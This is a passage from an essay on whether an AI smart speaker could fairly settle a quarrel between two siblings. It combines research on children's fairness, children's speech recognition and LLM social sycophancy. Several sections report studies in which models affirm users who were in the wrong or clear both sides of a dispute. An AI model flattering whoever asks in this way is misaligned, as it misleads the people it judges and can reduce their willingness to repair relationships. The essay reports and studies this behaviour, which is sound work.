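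This pattern probably favors the older child when a language model is the judge. Ana can tell a coherent story in which she does nothing wrong, whereas Ben may only say "No I didn't!" A model that works mainly from words may give her story more weight, even though telling it better doesn't make it more reliable. The AI can reduce this advantage by asking Ana direct questions. "Did you take the tablet out of his hands?" may get an admission that "Tell me what happened" wouldn't. However, the children in the study were talking to a researcher about quarrels that were already over. Ana may be less candid with the tablet at stake, especially if she lost a turn the last time she admitted something.

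Even an admission may not settle who is to blame. In *Two for flinching*, Recchia, Wainryb and Pasupathi asked 101 children and teenagers, aged 7, 11 and 16, about times they had hurt a younger sibling and a friend. The participants described hurting a friend as unusual and hard to foresee, but hurting a sibling as typical and ruthless, and also as provoked. A girl who admits to the AI that she hit her brother may therefore add that he had been kicking her chair all afternoon, and the AI would then need to know what happened that afternoon.

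The two children may not even agree on what the quarrel is about. *Children's Perceptions of Sibling Conflict During Middle Childhood*, which covers interviews with 108 pairs of siblings who averaged 11.1 and 8.2 years old, found that children in the same family rarely mentioned the same issues. Asking how the siblings usually get along may not help either, because Ross, Woody and colleagues (2000) found that siblings' ratings of their relationship were unrelated to one another.

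If the AI reminds both children that people tend to see a quarrel their own way, Ana will probably agree but assume the reminder is meant for Ben. Elashi and Mills (2015), in *Developing the Bias Blind Spot*, tested 88 children aged 7 to 10 and found that they thought other children were more likely to be biased than they themselves were. On a scale from 1 to 3, children in the second experiment rated their own chance of being biased by self-interest at 1.54 on average, and that of "a regular kid" at 2.17.

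### What one accusation is worth

An accusation is weak evidence if children accuse each other whether or not they are in the right. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that in every quarrel one child is in the right and the other is in the wrong, and that before anyone speaks, each is equally likely to be the one in the right. A child in the right blames the other 95% of the time, and a child in the wrong does so 80% of the time.

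Suppose Ana has 200 quarrels with Ben. She is in the right in 100 of them and blames Ben in 95 of those. She is in the wrong in the other 100 and blames him in 80. That makes 175 accusations, of which 95, or about 54%, are deserved. Her accusation therefore raises the probability that Ben is to blame only from 50% to 54%. If the AI ruled against Ben each time she accused him, it would be wrong about 46% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss.

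The AI would learn much more if she didn't blame him. She doesn't blame him in 25 of the 200 quarrels, and she is at fault in 20 of those 25, so the AI could be 80% sure that she was at fault.

The AI's initial assumption also matters more than the accusation. If it began 70% sure that Ana was in the right, perhaps because she is older or uses the speaker more, her accusation would raise that to only 73%. The AI would rule against Ben mainly because of its assumption, though it might cite Ana's story as its reason.

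Real accusations contain details, some of which may be implausible or easy to check, so a good questioner could do better than these figures. But the AI would first have to hear the details correctly.

### What the device hears and misses

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by word error rate. They count the words the system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, and divide the total by the number of words the person said. The rate can exceed 100% if the system adds enough words.

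Older smart speakers often misheard young children. Kim, Druga and colleagues (2022), in *Examining voice assistants in the context of children's speech*, recorded 28 children aged 5 to 10 and played the recordings to a 2019 Echo Dot. The speaker transcribed scripted phrases perfectly only 20% of the time for 5-year-olds, compared with 78% for 10-year-olds. When the children chose their own words in conversation, accuracy averaged 84% and didn't differ significantly by age. Even so, the children's utterances got meaningful, on-topic responses only about half the time.

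Recent speech recognition systems can do well in easy conditions. Two large versions of OpenAI's Whisper had word error rates of about 9% on children reading aloud, according to *Improving Child Speech Recognition and Reading Mistake Detection by Using Prompts* (2025). Ordinary talk is harder to recognize. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025), a review, gives a rate of 18% for children aged 3 to 5 in one collection of recordings, compared with 12% for adults. In recordings from head-mounted cameras in American homes, the rate was 30–37% for adults and 21–111% for children, with younger children at the higher end. Error rates also depend on the language. In *Arabic Little STT* (2025), the best version of Whisper had a 66% error rate with Arabic-speaking children. A company may get better results by tuning its product for children's voices, but the product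 also has to work when the microphone is across the room and two people are shouting.

Even at an 18% error rate, the system would get all eight words of "I had it first and she took it" right only about 20% of the time if errors were independent. Errors tend to cluster, so the real figure is probably higher, and many errors are harmless. But if the system drops the "not" from "I did not push her," it records Ben's denial as a confession.

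Whisper can also produce words when nobody has spoken. The review describes a way to avoid this by first running another program that finds the stretches of speech and sorts the speakers by type, such as adult or child. Ana and Ben are both children, so the assistant needs to recognize their individual voices to tell them apart, and a visiting cousin may have no voice profile.

Some of the evidence is nonverbal. When Ben says "She went like this" and shows how Ana shoved him, a smart speaker without a camera picks up only his words. It may also pick up a thud or a cry, but neither identifies who caused it. Audio models can also misclassify sounds. In *ChildVox* (2026), a benchmark of children's sounds and speech, a small version of Whisper scored 0.634 out of 1 at classifying children's vocalizations in one dataset. Larger models may do better.

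The device also misses whatever happened before someone spoke to it, including yesterday's turns and the promise Ana made in the car. Stored recordings could fill some of these gaps but would reduce the family's privacy. If Ben is out of the room when Ana asks who is right, he can't correct her account, and the AI may not know that he's absent.

### Language models judging adults' quarrels

Even an AI that hears every word correctly might still give an unsound verdict. Researchers have studied this mostly with adults, using posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and other users vote.

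Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 language models 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models affirmed what the writer had done in 51% of cases, about as often as random guessing would. In an earlier test of eight models, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, found that the models judged 42% of such writers not to be in the wrong on average, with individual models ranging from 18% to 65%.

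The forum's verdicts don't establish who was at fault, because the voters are strangers, many of them American, who have read only one side. But that makes the models' leniency more striking, because these writers looked guilty even in their own accounts. If Ana leaves out that she grabbed the tablet, a model has less reason to blame her than it had to blame many of those writers.

Such agreement can also affect the person who gets it. Cheng and her colleagues had 800 US adults discuss a real conflict from their past with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who used the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologize or repair the relationship. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had reported in a preprint that the sycophantic model was also less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. In another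 experiment, the effects were stronger among people who thought the adviser was more objective, which is a drawback for a smart speaker that families value as neutral. But the participants in these experiments averaged 38 years old, and an 8-year-old might react differently.

A device that remembers the child may be even more sycophantic. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), whose tests of personal advice also used posts from the forum, found that models are often more sycophantic when they have context from their interactions with a user. An assistant that has heard Ana complain about Ben for months may be a poor judge of her next complaint.

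### The same quarrel told from both sides

A model that clears someone the forum blames may be sycophantic, or it may disagree with the forum. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, distinguished these explanations by giving models both sides of the same conflict. They started with 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had cleared, and GPT-4o rewrote each one from the other person's point of view. The models had to say whether the writer of each version was in the wrong. A model with a consistent view should blame one of the two people, but the 11 models cleared both in 48% of pairs on average. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so in 15%, compared with 68% for a small Llama model.

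In one of these pairs, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went to a sports bar without making dinner, and the mother, in her version, asks whether she was wrong to take a much-needed night out with her coworkers. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, use the pair to illustrate sycophancy, with a model telling both the child and the mother that they had done nothing wrong.

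Klem and Peters tested four newer models on 1,000 pairs, using each model both in its consumer app and through its developer interface. They collected the apps' answers in May 2026. The table shows how often each model cleared both sides.

| Model | Developer interface | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

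Klem and Peters ran each app test three times in fresh conversations, and 91% of pairs gave the same result every time, so the differences are not just random variation. They couldn't determine the cause. It may be the instructions that companies add to make their apps warm and supportive, since other researchers have found that training a model to be warmer can make it more sycophantic. A company that builds a talking toy probably uses the developer interface but adds its own instructions, perhaps telling the model to be a child's cheerful best friend. The company can't predict from the rates in the table how such a toy would behave, so it should test the finished product with both sides of children's quarrels.

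These rates may be somewhat too high. Wang audited the original pairs in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* and found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Using only the faithful pairs lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial. Wang also found that DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it answers, cleared both sides in 49% of cases, compared with 66% for the related V3. More reasoning may therefore help, but it takes time, and people expect a smart speaker to answer quickly.

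The test also assumes that one side is in the right, which doesn't fit many children's quarrels. It counts clearing both people as a failure because the forum had sided with one of them. Neither Ana nor Ben is wrong to want the tablet, so a model that told them both so would be correct. That answer becomes a problem if each child asks alone and comes away believing the AI has awarded them the next turn.

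Sympathy by itself isn't sycophancy either. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) criticizes some other common measures of sycophancy, such as whether a reply validates the person's feelings. When human replies were rewritten to be more receptive to the other person, they scored as more sycophantic even though their conclusions hadn't changed. An AI can tell Ben that waiting is hard and still tell him it's Ana's turn.

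### Changing the model or the question

Companies could train or instruct the model to be less sycophantic, but they might overcorrect. When Cheng and her colleagues told models to be less validating, the models stopped affirming people even where it was appropriate. Adding "when it is appropriate to do so" didn't solve the problem, because the models then tended to affirm either almost everyone or almost no one. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), which proposes a training method, reports over-criticalness alongside sycophancy so that readers can see the trade-off. In a dispute between siblings, a model that is too critical of whoever asks would favor the other child instead.

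Rewriting a child's question in the third person doesn't add any facts the child left out. "Ben won't give me the tablet, am I right?" would become "Ana says Ben won't give her the tablet. Is she right?", and the model would still have only Ana's account. In the *ELEPHANT* tests, this kind of rewriting reduced how often GPT-4o cleared both sides from 40% to 35%, but the rate for one Llama model rose from 67% to 68%.

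### Hearing both children

Getting both accounts in one conversation should help more, because the model can't simply agree with the user when two users want opposite things. The tests above don't show how well this works, since they put each side in a separate conversation. The model might still favor the child who speaks last or explains better.

Suppose the invented rates from earlier hold, and Ana and Ben each decide independently whether to blame the other. In 100 quarrels, both would do so in 76, only one would in 23, and neither would in the remaining one. The lone accuser would be in the right in 19 of the 23. If the AI sided with the lone accuser in those 23 quarrels and guessed in the other 77, it would be right 57.5% of the time on average. It would be right just as often after hearing only Ana, if it sided with her whenever she blamed Ben and against her whenever she didn't.

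So hearing Ben wouldn't make the AI right more often overall, but it would let the AI recognize more of the quarrels in which it has decent evidence. With only Ana's account, it could be at least 80% sure in 12.5% of quarrels. With both accounts, it could be about 83% sure in 23% of them. In the rest, it would know that it was guessing and could decline to say who was right.

At home the children wouldn't decide independently, because Ben is likely to answer an accusation with one of his own. But their accounts can also agree on some facts. If Ana and Ben both say that Ana put the tablet down to get a drink, that is probably true, and it may be all the AI needs to know. The AI should look for points of agreement, particularly where a child admits something that doesn't help their case.

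### Restating each account

Restating what each child said guards against mishearing, but it doesn't show that the child's account is true. Careless wording can make an unverified account sound like a finding, as in "Ben took the tablet while you were using it." The AI can make clear that this is Ana's claim by saying, "Ana says Ben took the tablet while she was using it. Ben, what do you say?"

Restating can also reveal what an older child has left out. After summarizing Ana's account, the AI could ask Ben, "Is anything missing?" It should avoid leading questions such as "Did she grab it?", since a 5-year-old may say yes just because the question makes it sound likely. Once Ben has raised the point himself, the AI can ask Ana about it directly.

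If Ana then admits to grabbing the tablet, the AI should be careful about how it uses her admission. Ruling against her because of it might be correct, but it would also teach her to deny it next time, as Ben already does.

### Conditional answers

An AI that can't establish the facts can still say what should happen in each case: "If Ana put the tablet down and left, Ben can have a turn. If she was still using it, he should give it back." The children know more than the AI does about which case is true.

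A conditional answer can also be the same whichever child asks, which makes sycophancy easy to test for. A company could give its model Ana's version of a hundred invented quarrels and then Ben's, and check whether the rule changes. If the model tells Ana that leaving the room ends a turn but tells Ben that it doesn't, it is adjusting the rule to please the child.

Conditional answers work best when both children saw whether the condition was met, or when someone can check. "If there's homework on the table, Ana goes first" can end the argument, because Ben can go and look. "If Ben pushed you on purpose" is much less useful, because Ana and Ben are each sure of a different answer. Each child may also remember only the half that suits them, so the AI should keep the conditions short and ask the children which one applies before anyone gets the tablet.

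Even if the AI knows who left the room, it still has to choose a rule, because families may disagree about whether leaving ends a turn.

### Declining to assign blame

How sure the AI should be before it blames a child depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a family thinks that blaming an innocent child is four times as bad as letting a guilty one off. The AI should then assign blame only when it is at least 80% sure, the point at which it would expect four correct verdicts for every wrong one. With the invented rates, hearing one child accuse the other makes the AI only 54% sure. If it has heard from both children and only one accuses the other, it can be 83% sure, which is just enough to assign blame. In the other 77 of every 100 quarrels, it should decline to do so.

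Parents who come in after a quarrel has started also don't know how it began, but they can see the room. An AI that has only the two children's self-serving stories has a stronger reason to decline to settle the dispute.

The AI can decline to say who was at fault and still help. It might say, "I didn't see what happened, so I can't say who started it. What do you need to fix now?" This gives the children the real reason it won't answer and lets them choose between a coin toss, a plan of their own or a parent's help. Saying "You both had a part in it" would blame both children when one of them may have done nothing.

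The child who did nothing may still be unhappy. If Ana knocked over the juice and blamed Ben, Ben wants somebody to say that he didn't do it. An AI that didn't see the spill can't honestly tell him that, but it can say that Ana blaming him doesn't prove he did it, and then ask them both to get a cloth.

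## Whether there is a fair answer to give

Suppose Ana and Ben agree on all the facts about the tablet, including Ana's homework. An AI that knew these facts would still have to decide how much weight to give each of them. If only one way of dividing the hour before dinner is fair, the AI can announce it. If several are defensible, announcing one means choosing one child's idea of fairness over the other's, or replacing both with the developer's.

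Research on how children divide things can show which divisions each child is likely to accept, and whether people share a standard widely enough for an AI to apply it without asking the family. It can't establish which division is right, because most 8-year-olds could be wrong.

### Damon's stages

The usual starting point is a set of interviews from the 1970s, in which the American psychologist William Damon asked children how to share out rewards. In *The Social World of the Child* (1977), he described how their reasoning changed with age. At about 4, children thought they should get something because they wanted it, or gave a reason that happened to favor them, such as being the biggest. At 5 or 6, they insisted that everybody get the same, whatever the circumstances. A little later, they argued that a child who had worked harder deserved more. From about 8, they also considered need,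 and began to weigh competing claims and look for a compromise.

If Damon was right, Ana and Ben disagree partly because of their ages, and both could be arguing in good faith. Ben has just reached the stage at which fair means everyone gets the same, while Ana is old enough to think that homework gives her a special claim.

Later research found the stages less distinct. *Non-Egalitarian Allocations among Preschool Peers in a Face-to-Face Bargaining Task* reports that many early researchers asked children to divide rewards between two imaginary people. When researchers used real rewards instead, some 4- and 5-year-olds shared them. *Young Children's Development of Fairness Preference* cites an experiment in which even 19-month-olds looked longer when one puppet received both of two items than when each puppet received one. Researchers treat a longer look as a sign of surprise, so the infants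 probably expected an equal division, though they may not have thought it was right.

### Knowing the rule and following it

Damon also had children share real candy bars, and many of them reasoned less fairly about these than about imaginary ones. In *I Should but I Won't* (Smith, Blake and Harris, 2013), children aged 3 to 8 readily said that they and others should share equally, but they often didn't do it. In a second study, 7- and 8-year-olds correctly predicted that they would share equally, and 3- to 6-year-olds correctly predicted that they would favor themselves. The younger children knew the rule but gave it less weight when it meant keeping less for themselves. Weak willpower doesn't explain this, since they already expected to favor themselves. Ben may likewise agree with the speaker that people should share without agreeing to hand over the tablet.

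*Egalitarianism in young children* (Fehr, Bernhard and Rockenbach, 2008) examined how having to give something up affects whether children share. In the study, 229 Swiss children aged 3 to 8 made three choices about sweets, each involving an anonymous partner. In one, the child could keep two sweets or keep one and give the other to the partner. When the partner came from the child's own school or playgroup, 8.7% of 3- and 4-year-olds shared, as did 22% of 5- and 6-year-olds and 45% of 7- and 8-year-olds. When the partner came from somewhere else, only 12% of the oldest group shared.

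In the other two choices, the child got one sweet either way and decided whether the partner got one or none, or whether the partner got one or two. Among 7- and 8-year-olds with partners from their own school, 78% gave the partner a sweet in the first case to make things equal, and 80% withheld a second sweet in the other case to keep things equal. Younger children's choices were no different from guessing, but equality may matter to some of them too. In *The effects of intergroup competition on prosocial behaviors in young children*, 67% of children aged 5½ to 6½ chose equality when the partner could have had more. That study also involved winning and losing against another group, which could have made the children less generous.

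Fehr and colleagues found that children who were the youngest in their family were 17% less willing to share than children with younger siblings, and that only children shared more than children with siblings. This bears on Ben, but none of the children was dividing anything with a brother or sister at the time. Youngest children may share less because they are used to getting less or to getting their way.

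### Getting less and getting more

A child who objects to an unequal division may care about equality or may just dislike having less. In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015) separated these reactions by testing 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. An experimenter laid out treats for both children, and one of them decided whether to accept. If that child refused, neither got anything. Some deciders were offered one treat while their partner got four, and others were offered the reverse.

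Children in all seven societies came to refuse offers that gave them less, by the age of 4 to 6 in the United States and Canada but only by about 10 in the Maya community in Mexico. Only children in the United States, Canada and Uganda came to refuse offers that gave them more, and they did so years later. An earlier paper, *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* (McAuliffe, Blake and colleagues, 2013), puts the first reaction at about age 4 and the second at about 8.

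In a Western home, then, Ben is old enough to protest if Ana gets 40 minutes and he gets 20. Ana has only just reached the age when children start to mind having too much. An AI can expect a complaint from whichever child gets less, but it shouldn't count on the other to notice a problem.

The complaint is also not always about fairness. A child who gives up one treat so that another child won't get four leaves both worse off. Blake and colleagues suggest that this could be an early sense of fairness that covers only unfairness to oneself, or an attempt to keep up with a rival. The pairs in their study were of similar age and the same sex, and many knew each other, but brothers and sisters have had more time to become rivals.

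### The fifth eraser

In *Children Discard a Resource to Avoid Inequity*, Shaw and Olson (2012) told children about two others who had tidied their room and would get two erasers each as a prize, with a fifth left over. Children aged 6 to 8 tended to throw the fifth eraser away rather than give it to one of the two. They also tended to throw it away rather than keep it and have more than another child.

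Other researchers have repeated the experiment elsewhere. More than 90% of children aged 6 to 8 in the United States and Israel threw the fifth eraser away, compared with about 70% in China, according to *The Dilemma of Dividing Five Candies Between Two Children* (2024), an article for young readers co-written by Shoham Choshen-Hillel, who ran the comparison. The children were less likely to throw away more valuable items, though about half still chose to discard a smartphone or money. Choshen-Hillel's team suspects that the Chinese children thought the erasers were worth more. If so, the difference between countries may have little to do with fairness.

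Antfolk, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *No Signs of Inclusive Fitness or Reciprocal Altruism in Advantageous Inequity Aversion*, tested 120 Finnish children aged 4 to 8. The children could either take an extra eraser, which gave them one more than another child, or throw it away. Among the 4-year-olds, 58% took it, compared with 4% of the 8-year-olds. Most 5-year-olds already threw it away, which was earlier than the researchers had expected. Each child with a sibling then divided five erasers among themselves, a sibling, a friend and a stranger. Seventeen of the 21 eight-year-olds gave everyone one and threw the last away, compared with nine of the 20 five-year-olds. The children treated the sibling much like the stranger.

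This second task is unusually close to the tablet case because the child divides something with a real brother or sister. But the sibling wasn't in the room, nobody had been shouting, and some children didn't realize they would keep the erasers. Anger could matter a lot. In *Factors of children's allocation behavior*, children discarded tokens to make shares equal in only 20.7% of cases overall. When they were sharing with someone they disliked, the figure rose to 42% if tokens were plentiful and 70% if they were scarce. The tablet is scarce, and Ana may dislike Ben strongly when she calls the speaker. If the AI proposes that nobody use the tablet until dinner, she might agree out of spite, even though she would still have her homework to do.

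Children can also correct an inequality that already exists. Shaw and Olson (2013), in *All inequality is not equal*, told children aged 6 to 8 that one child had three erasers and another had one, then handed them two more to give out. Twenty-four of the 28 gave both to the child with fewer. When the children had two $20 bills to give out, only five of 28 did this and the rest gave one bill to each child, presumably because two bills would have been far too much to make up for two erasers. Counting Ana's earlier 20 minutes against her is the same kind of correction. It has the same problem, because 20 minutes of homework and 20 minutes of feeding a fish are not worth the same.

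### Effort and need

According to Shaw and Olson's review of earlier work, children younger than about 6 tend to divide things equally whenever they can, while older children give more weight to merit. Younger children still consider effort. Baumard, Mascaro and Chevallier (2012) found that when preschoolers had to give one character more, they favored the one who had worked harder. But effort doesn't help much in a dispute over the tablet, because neither child has earned it.

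Need is more helpful for finding a fair answer. Killen and her colleagues asked 136 children to divide things between a hard-working character and a lazy one. Some were luxuries, and others were necessities that the characters needed to avoid harm. Children aged 3 to 5 treated both kinds alike. Those aged 6 to 8 gave more weight to hard work when dividing luxuries, but based their decisions on the characters' welfare when dividing necessities.

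Ana could use this distinction to argue that her homework should come first because it is a necessity and feeding the fish is a luxury. An 8-year-old can probably follow that argument, but a 5-year-old may not. The study doesn't show, though, that children would count homework as a necessity. Handing it in late is unpleasant but not harmful in the way going without food or medicine is. Ben may also suspect that Ana started needing to do homework only when he asked for a turn.

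### Whose tablet it is

All these experiments begin with sweets, stickers or erasers that belong to nobody yet. In many quarrels at home, the thing already belongs to one of the children, who may see no reason to divide it.

Even very young children have ideas about ownership. *Determining Who Owns What* (Friedman and Neary, 2008) found that children aged 2 to 4 tended to assume that a toy belonged to whoever had it first. *Young Children Give Priority to Ownership When Judging Who Should Use an Object* (Neary and Friedman, 2014) found that children sided with an object's owner over someone who was already using it. So Ben is old enough to understand "It's mine" as a reason, even if he hates it.

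In *Negotiating Principles of Entitlement in Sibling Property Disputes*, Hildy Ross (1996) studied quarrels between young brothers and sisters. The children tended to put the owner's claim ahead of that of the child holding the object, but their parents did not reliably back the owner. A parent who wants peace, or wants to teach generosity, has good reasons to tell an owner to share. But the owner may then find that her parents don't consistently uphold the right they recognized when they gave her the object as a birthday present.

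Ownership and sharing can coexist if the owner decides whether to lend the thing and good owners choose to share. Saying "It's Ana's tablet, so ask her for a turn" respects her claim and lets her be generous. *The Dilemma of Dividing Five Candies* suggests letting the person who would get less make the decision. A boy whose mother gives his brother the only ticket to a game may be furious, but if she lets him choose between his brother going and nobody going, he will sometimes let his brother go and feel proud of it. This works less well with the tablet, because Ben would have to choose between Ana using it and nobody using it, and a 5-year-old could easily pick nobody.

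### Four ways to divide the hour

The ruling described earlier gave each child 40 minutes over the whole day. That is only one of at least four defensible answers.

| Standard | Next hour: Ana | Next hour: Ben | Whole day: Ana | Whole day: Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split of the time left | 30 min | 30 min | 50 min | 30 min |
| Homework first, then an equal split | 40 min | 20 min | 60 min | 20 min |
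| Equal time over the whole day | 20 min | 40 min | 40 min | 40 min |
| The owner decides | Ana chooses | What she leaves | At least 20 min | At most 60 min |

The first three all split something equally, but they differ in what they count, so Ben's share can be as little as 20 minutes or as much as 40. All three leave Ana the 20 minutes she needs to finish her homework. She and Ben disagree about whether that time should count toward her share.

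An equal split of the remaining hour has a second justification. Suppose Ana has already played on the tablet for 20 minutes and now needs it for 20 minutes of homework, which doesn't count as a turn. That leaves 40 minutes for play. If both children are to play for the same time over the whole day, Ana gets 10 more minutes and Ben gets 30, so each has played for 30. Counting her homework, Ana also has the tablet for 30 minutes of the next hour. A child who cares only about equal turns now and a child who wants to take homework and past play into account could therefore agree on 30 minutes each for different reasons.

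That agreement depends on the numbers. If Ana's first 20 minutes had also been homework, equal play would mean 20 minutes each, and she would have the tablet for 40 of the next 60 minutes.

### What a 5-year-old and an 8-year-old would favor

It matters whether the child is judging someone else's quarrel or their own. A 5-year-old hearing about two other children would probably say 30 minutes each. There is good evidence that children of that age like equal shares, but it comes mostly from studies of dividing objects they can see and count, rather than time. The 5-year-old might also want to make up for Ana's earlier turn, since the younger children in Dunham and colleagues' coin experiment were divided over whether to favor a child who had fewer stickers.

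Ben will probably want 40 minutes, or the whole hour. In the Swiss experiment, more than three-quarters of the 5- and 6-year-olds kept both sweets even when their partner came from their own school. If someone tells Ben that he gets 40 minutes if everyone's total for the day is made equal, he may accept this principle at once and drop it tomorrow, when he is the one who has already had a turn.

An 8-year-old onlooker would quite likely equalize the children's time over the whole day. The evidence is fairly strong: in both Shaw and Olson's eraser experiment and Dunham's experiment, most children of about that age gave more to the child who had less. But she might instead put homework first, which would lead to the opposite result and give Ana 40 minutes. Killen's findings make that plausible but don't show that it is likely. No experiment described here asked children to weigh homework against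 an earlier turn.

Ana has an interest in the result, so she will probably favor homework first or remind everyone whose tablet it is. Still, 45% of children her age in the Swiss experiment gave up a sweet for equality, and she may accept 30 minutes each if her homework fits. She may also be fairer when others are watching. Yale Daily News' *Fairness develops early, Yale study finds* (2012) reports that children of about 7 acted on their sense of fairness more often when people were looking, and some of the Finnish children said they would take more if nobody were watching. An AI might get a more generous proposal from Ana by asking her in front of Ben than by asking her alone.

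These are predictions about typical children, and the AI shouldn't use them to decide what Ana and Ben deserve. Even in the Finnish experiment, four of the 21 eight-year-olds didn't divide the erasers equally.

### A common standard or the family's own

Some people would have the AI apply a standard that nearly everyone shares, such as dividing things equally unless there is a good reason not to. Infants seem to expect equal shares, and children in all seven societies Blake studied came to refuse a smaller share. Most children in the United States, Israel and China wasted an eraser to keep shares equal. A common standard would also give every child the same answer, including a girl whose parents always let her brother go first.

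The shared part doesn't settle much. Ana and Ben could both accept equal shares unless there is a good reason, and still disagree about whether homework is one. The seven-society study also found less agreement than it first seems. Children in all seven societies objected to getting less than others, but a child who wanted more than everyone else would object to that too. In four of the societies, children showed no objection to getting more. That may change as they grow up, and the study included no one older than 15.

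Cultures also differ over whether rewards should depend on merit. Schäfer, Haun and Tomasello (2015), in *Fair Is Not Fair Everywhere*, had children from three societies share rewards from a joint task. Children from a modern Western society divided them in proportion to what each had contributed. Those from an African pastoralist society led by elders ignored contribution, and those from a hunter-gatherer society divided the rewards more equally than either. An AI that rewards the child who tidied up more would be applying a local custom, though its developers might consider it common sense.

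Others therefore want the AI to apply the household's own rule. Two families can disagree about whether a present is for sharing, whether homework counts as screen time and whether yesterday's turns still matter, without either being wrong. Similarly, in robotics, HRI Value Compass, under *Equity*, describes a fair robot as one that treats users according to their individual needs and is sensitive to differences in culture and preferences.

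Families differ, but a household rule can still be unfair. If the rule is that boys go first, an AI that applies it makes favoritism look impartial. One way to check a rule is to imagine the children's situations swapped. "Homework first" passes, because the younger child would go first if he were the one with homework. "Eight-year-olds get longer than five-year-olds" also passes, because he will be eight one day. "The oldest always chooses" fails, because he will never be the oldest. Some families would defend that rule anyway, perhaps because the oldest also has more chores, so failing the check is a reason for the AI to ask about a rule before applying it.

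Many families will have no rule, or the parents will have different ones. The AI could then explain all four standards, but that is too many for a 5-year-old, and each child will tend to pick the one that favors them. An equal split of the time left seems the best starting point for Ana and Ben, because Ben can understand it, Ana can still finish her homework, and the AI needs to know very little to suggest it. The AI should present it as one fair answer among several: "You could have 30 minutes each. Does your family have a rule about homework?" If the children agree on what the rule is, the AI should use that instead.

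### What children say about fair machines

Some researchers have studied whether children think people should be fair to robots. In *When it is ok to give the Robot Less* (2023), children judged an unequal division to be less unfair when a robot got the smaller share, and this difference was larger among older children. These results concern robots as recipients, so they don't show whether children would want a robot to decide who gets what.

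There is less evidence on fairness by machines, and none of it comes from children who had just had a quarrel settled by an AI. *Scaffolding Children's Sensemaking around Algorithmic Fairness* reports discussions of three invented cases with 16 US children aged 8 to 12. In one case, a computer gave a school extra boxes of supplies according to how much money its neighborhood donated. All 12 children who discussed it doubted the computer's abilities, and seven preferred to have people deal with the unfairness. In another, a smart speaker failed to respond to a boy who had just moved from Mexico, and only one of 14 children preferred to have people deal with it. Children may care more about having a human in charge when the machine is distributing things, though the samples are tiny and the children came from places with a technology industry.

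The children also accepted that unequal treatment could be fair. One girl, who took part with her sibling, said that clothes for a 12-year-old might cost more than clothes for a 9-year-old, so the two could get different amounts of money and "it's still fair." She would probably understand why Ana's homework might matter. Another child said that his retainers made some sounds hard to pronounce, so the speaker might not understand him. Ben could have the same problem even without retainers. Pupils in middle-school workshops run by Levinson, Charisi and colleagues (2025) for *Let us make robots "Think in child!"* also raised concerns that robots' sensors were inaccessible.

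Not every child is so critical. The same paper cites research by Skinner in which children equated fairness in AI agents with kindness, and took kind communication as evidence that an agent was fair. An AI with a warm voice could seem fair to Ben even as it gave him 20 minutes. Children's willingness to have robots around doesn't settle the matter either, because robots in other roles, such as shop assistants, don't have to take sides. The World Economic Forum's *Children’s ethical standards can help us build human-centric AI* (2023) describes a Dutch survey of 374 children aged 4 to 16, in which 55.3% could imagine a robot seller in shops and wanted its help.

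Children's ideas of unfairness also vary from place to place. UNICEF's case study *Honda Research Institute Japan & European Commission, Joint Research Centre* reports that the developers of Haru, a prototype companion robot, discussed fairness with 20 schoolchildren in Japan and 24 in Uganda. The Ugandan children emphasized physical safety and scarcity, such as having to sleep outside because a house was overcrowded. The Japanese children talked more about psychological harm, such as adults scolding children without understanding why they acted as they did. The Japanese group came from a high school and the Ugandan group from a primary school, so age could explain part of the difference. Children who tested Haru also wanted to understand its behavior and intentions. For Ben, that might mean hearing why Ana's homework matters before the AI tells him to wait.

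## Whether children would defer too much to a machine

If the AI tells Ben why Ana's homework matters and he then waits his turn, the explanation may have persuaded him, or he may have given in because the AI said so. Some parents in the Alexa study felt that their children listened to the smart speaker more than to them. A child who defers to the AI may accept a bad answer, and children who regularly get answers from it may stop working things out for themselves. There is a fair amount of indirect evidence about the first problem but almost none about the second.

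### What children think a speaker is

Ben probably thinks of the speaker differently than Ana does. In *Alexa, are you real?*, Hamzagic reports that Xu and Warschauer interviewed children aged 3 to 6, and more than 85% thought a smart speaker had mental abilities, such as remembering things. More than 65% thought it had emotional ones. Most of them also knew it was a small device that people had programmed.

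Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023), in *The minds of machines*, showed 127 children aged 4 to 11 short videos of an Alexa speaker, a Roomba robot vacuum and a small humanoid robot called Nao. They then asked the children about each machine, including whether it could think, have feelings and know good from bad. On a scale from 0 to 3, the children rated Alexa's mental abilities at 1.06 on average, close to "a little bit" and about the same as Nao's. Ratings fell by about 0.16 for each year of age, so a typical 5-year-old would rate a machine about half a point higher than a typical 8-year-old. Kushnir says in the Duke Institute for Brain Sciences' *'Roomba is like your pet and Alexa is like your friend'* that children thought Alexa knew right from wrong, though the ratings suggest that many of them thought so only weakly.

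The researchers also described Alexa saying something that made a person cry. Only 24% of the children thought it had done this on purpose, but 79% thought it could have chosen not to. Younger children were more likely to think it had this choice, and by about age 10 children no longer tended to believe this. This weakens the argument that a child can lose a dispute settled by a speaker without feeling that anyone preferred the other child. If Ben thinks the speaker could have chosen differently, he may conclude that it likes Ana better.

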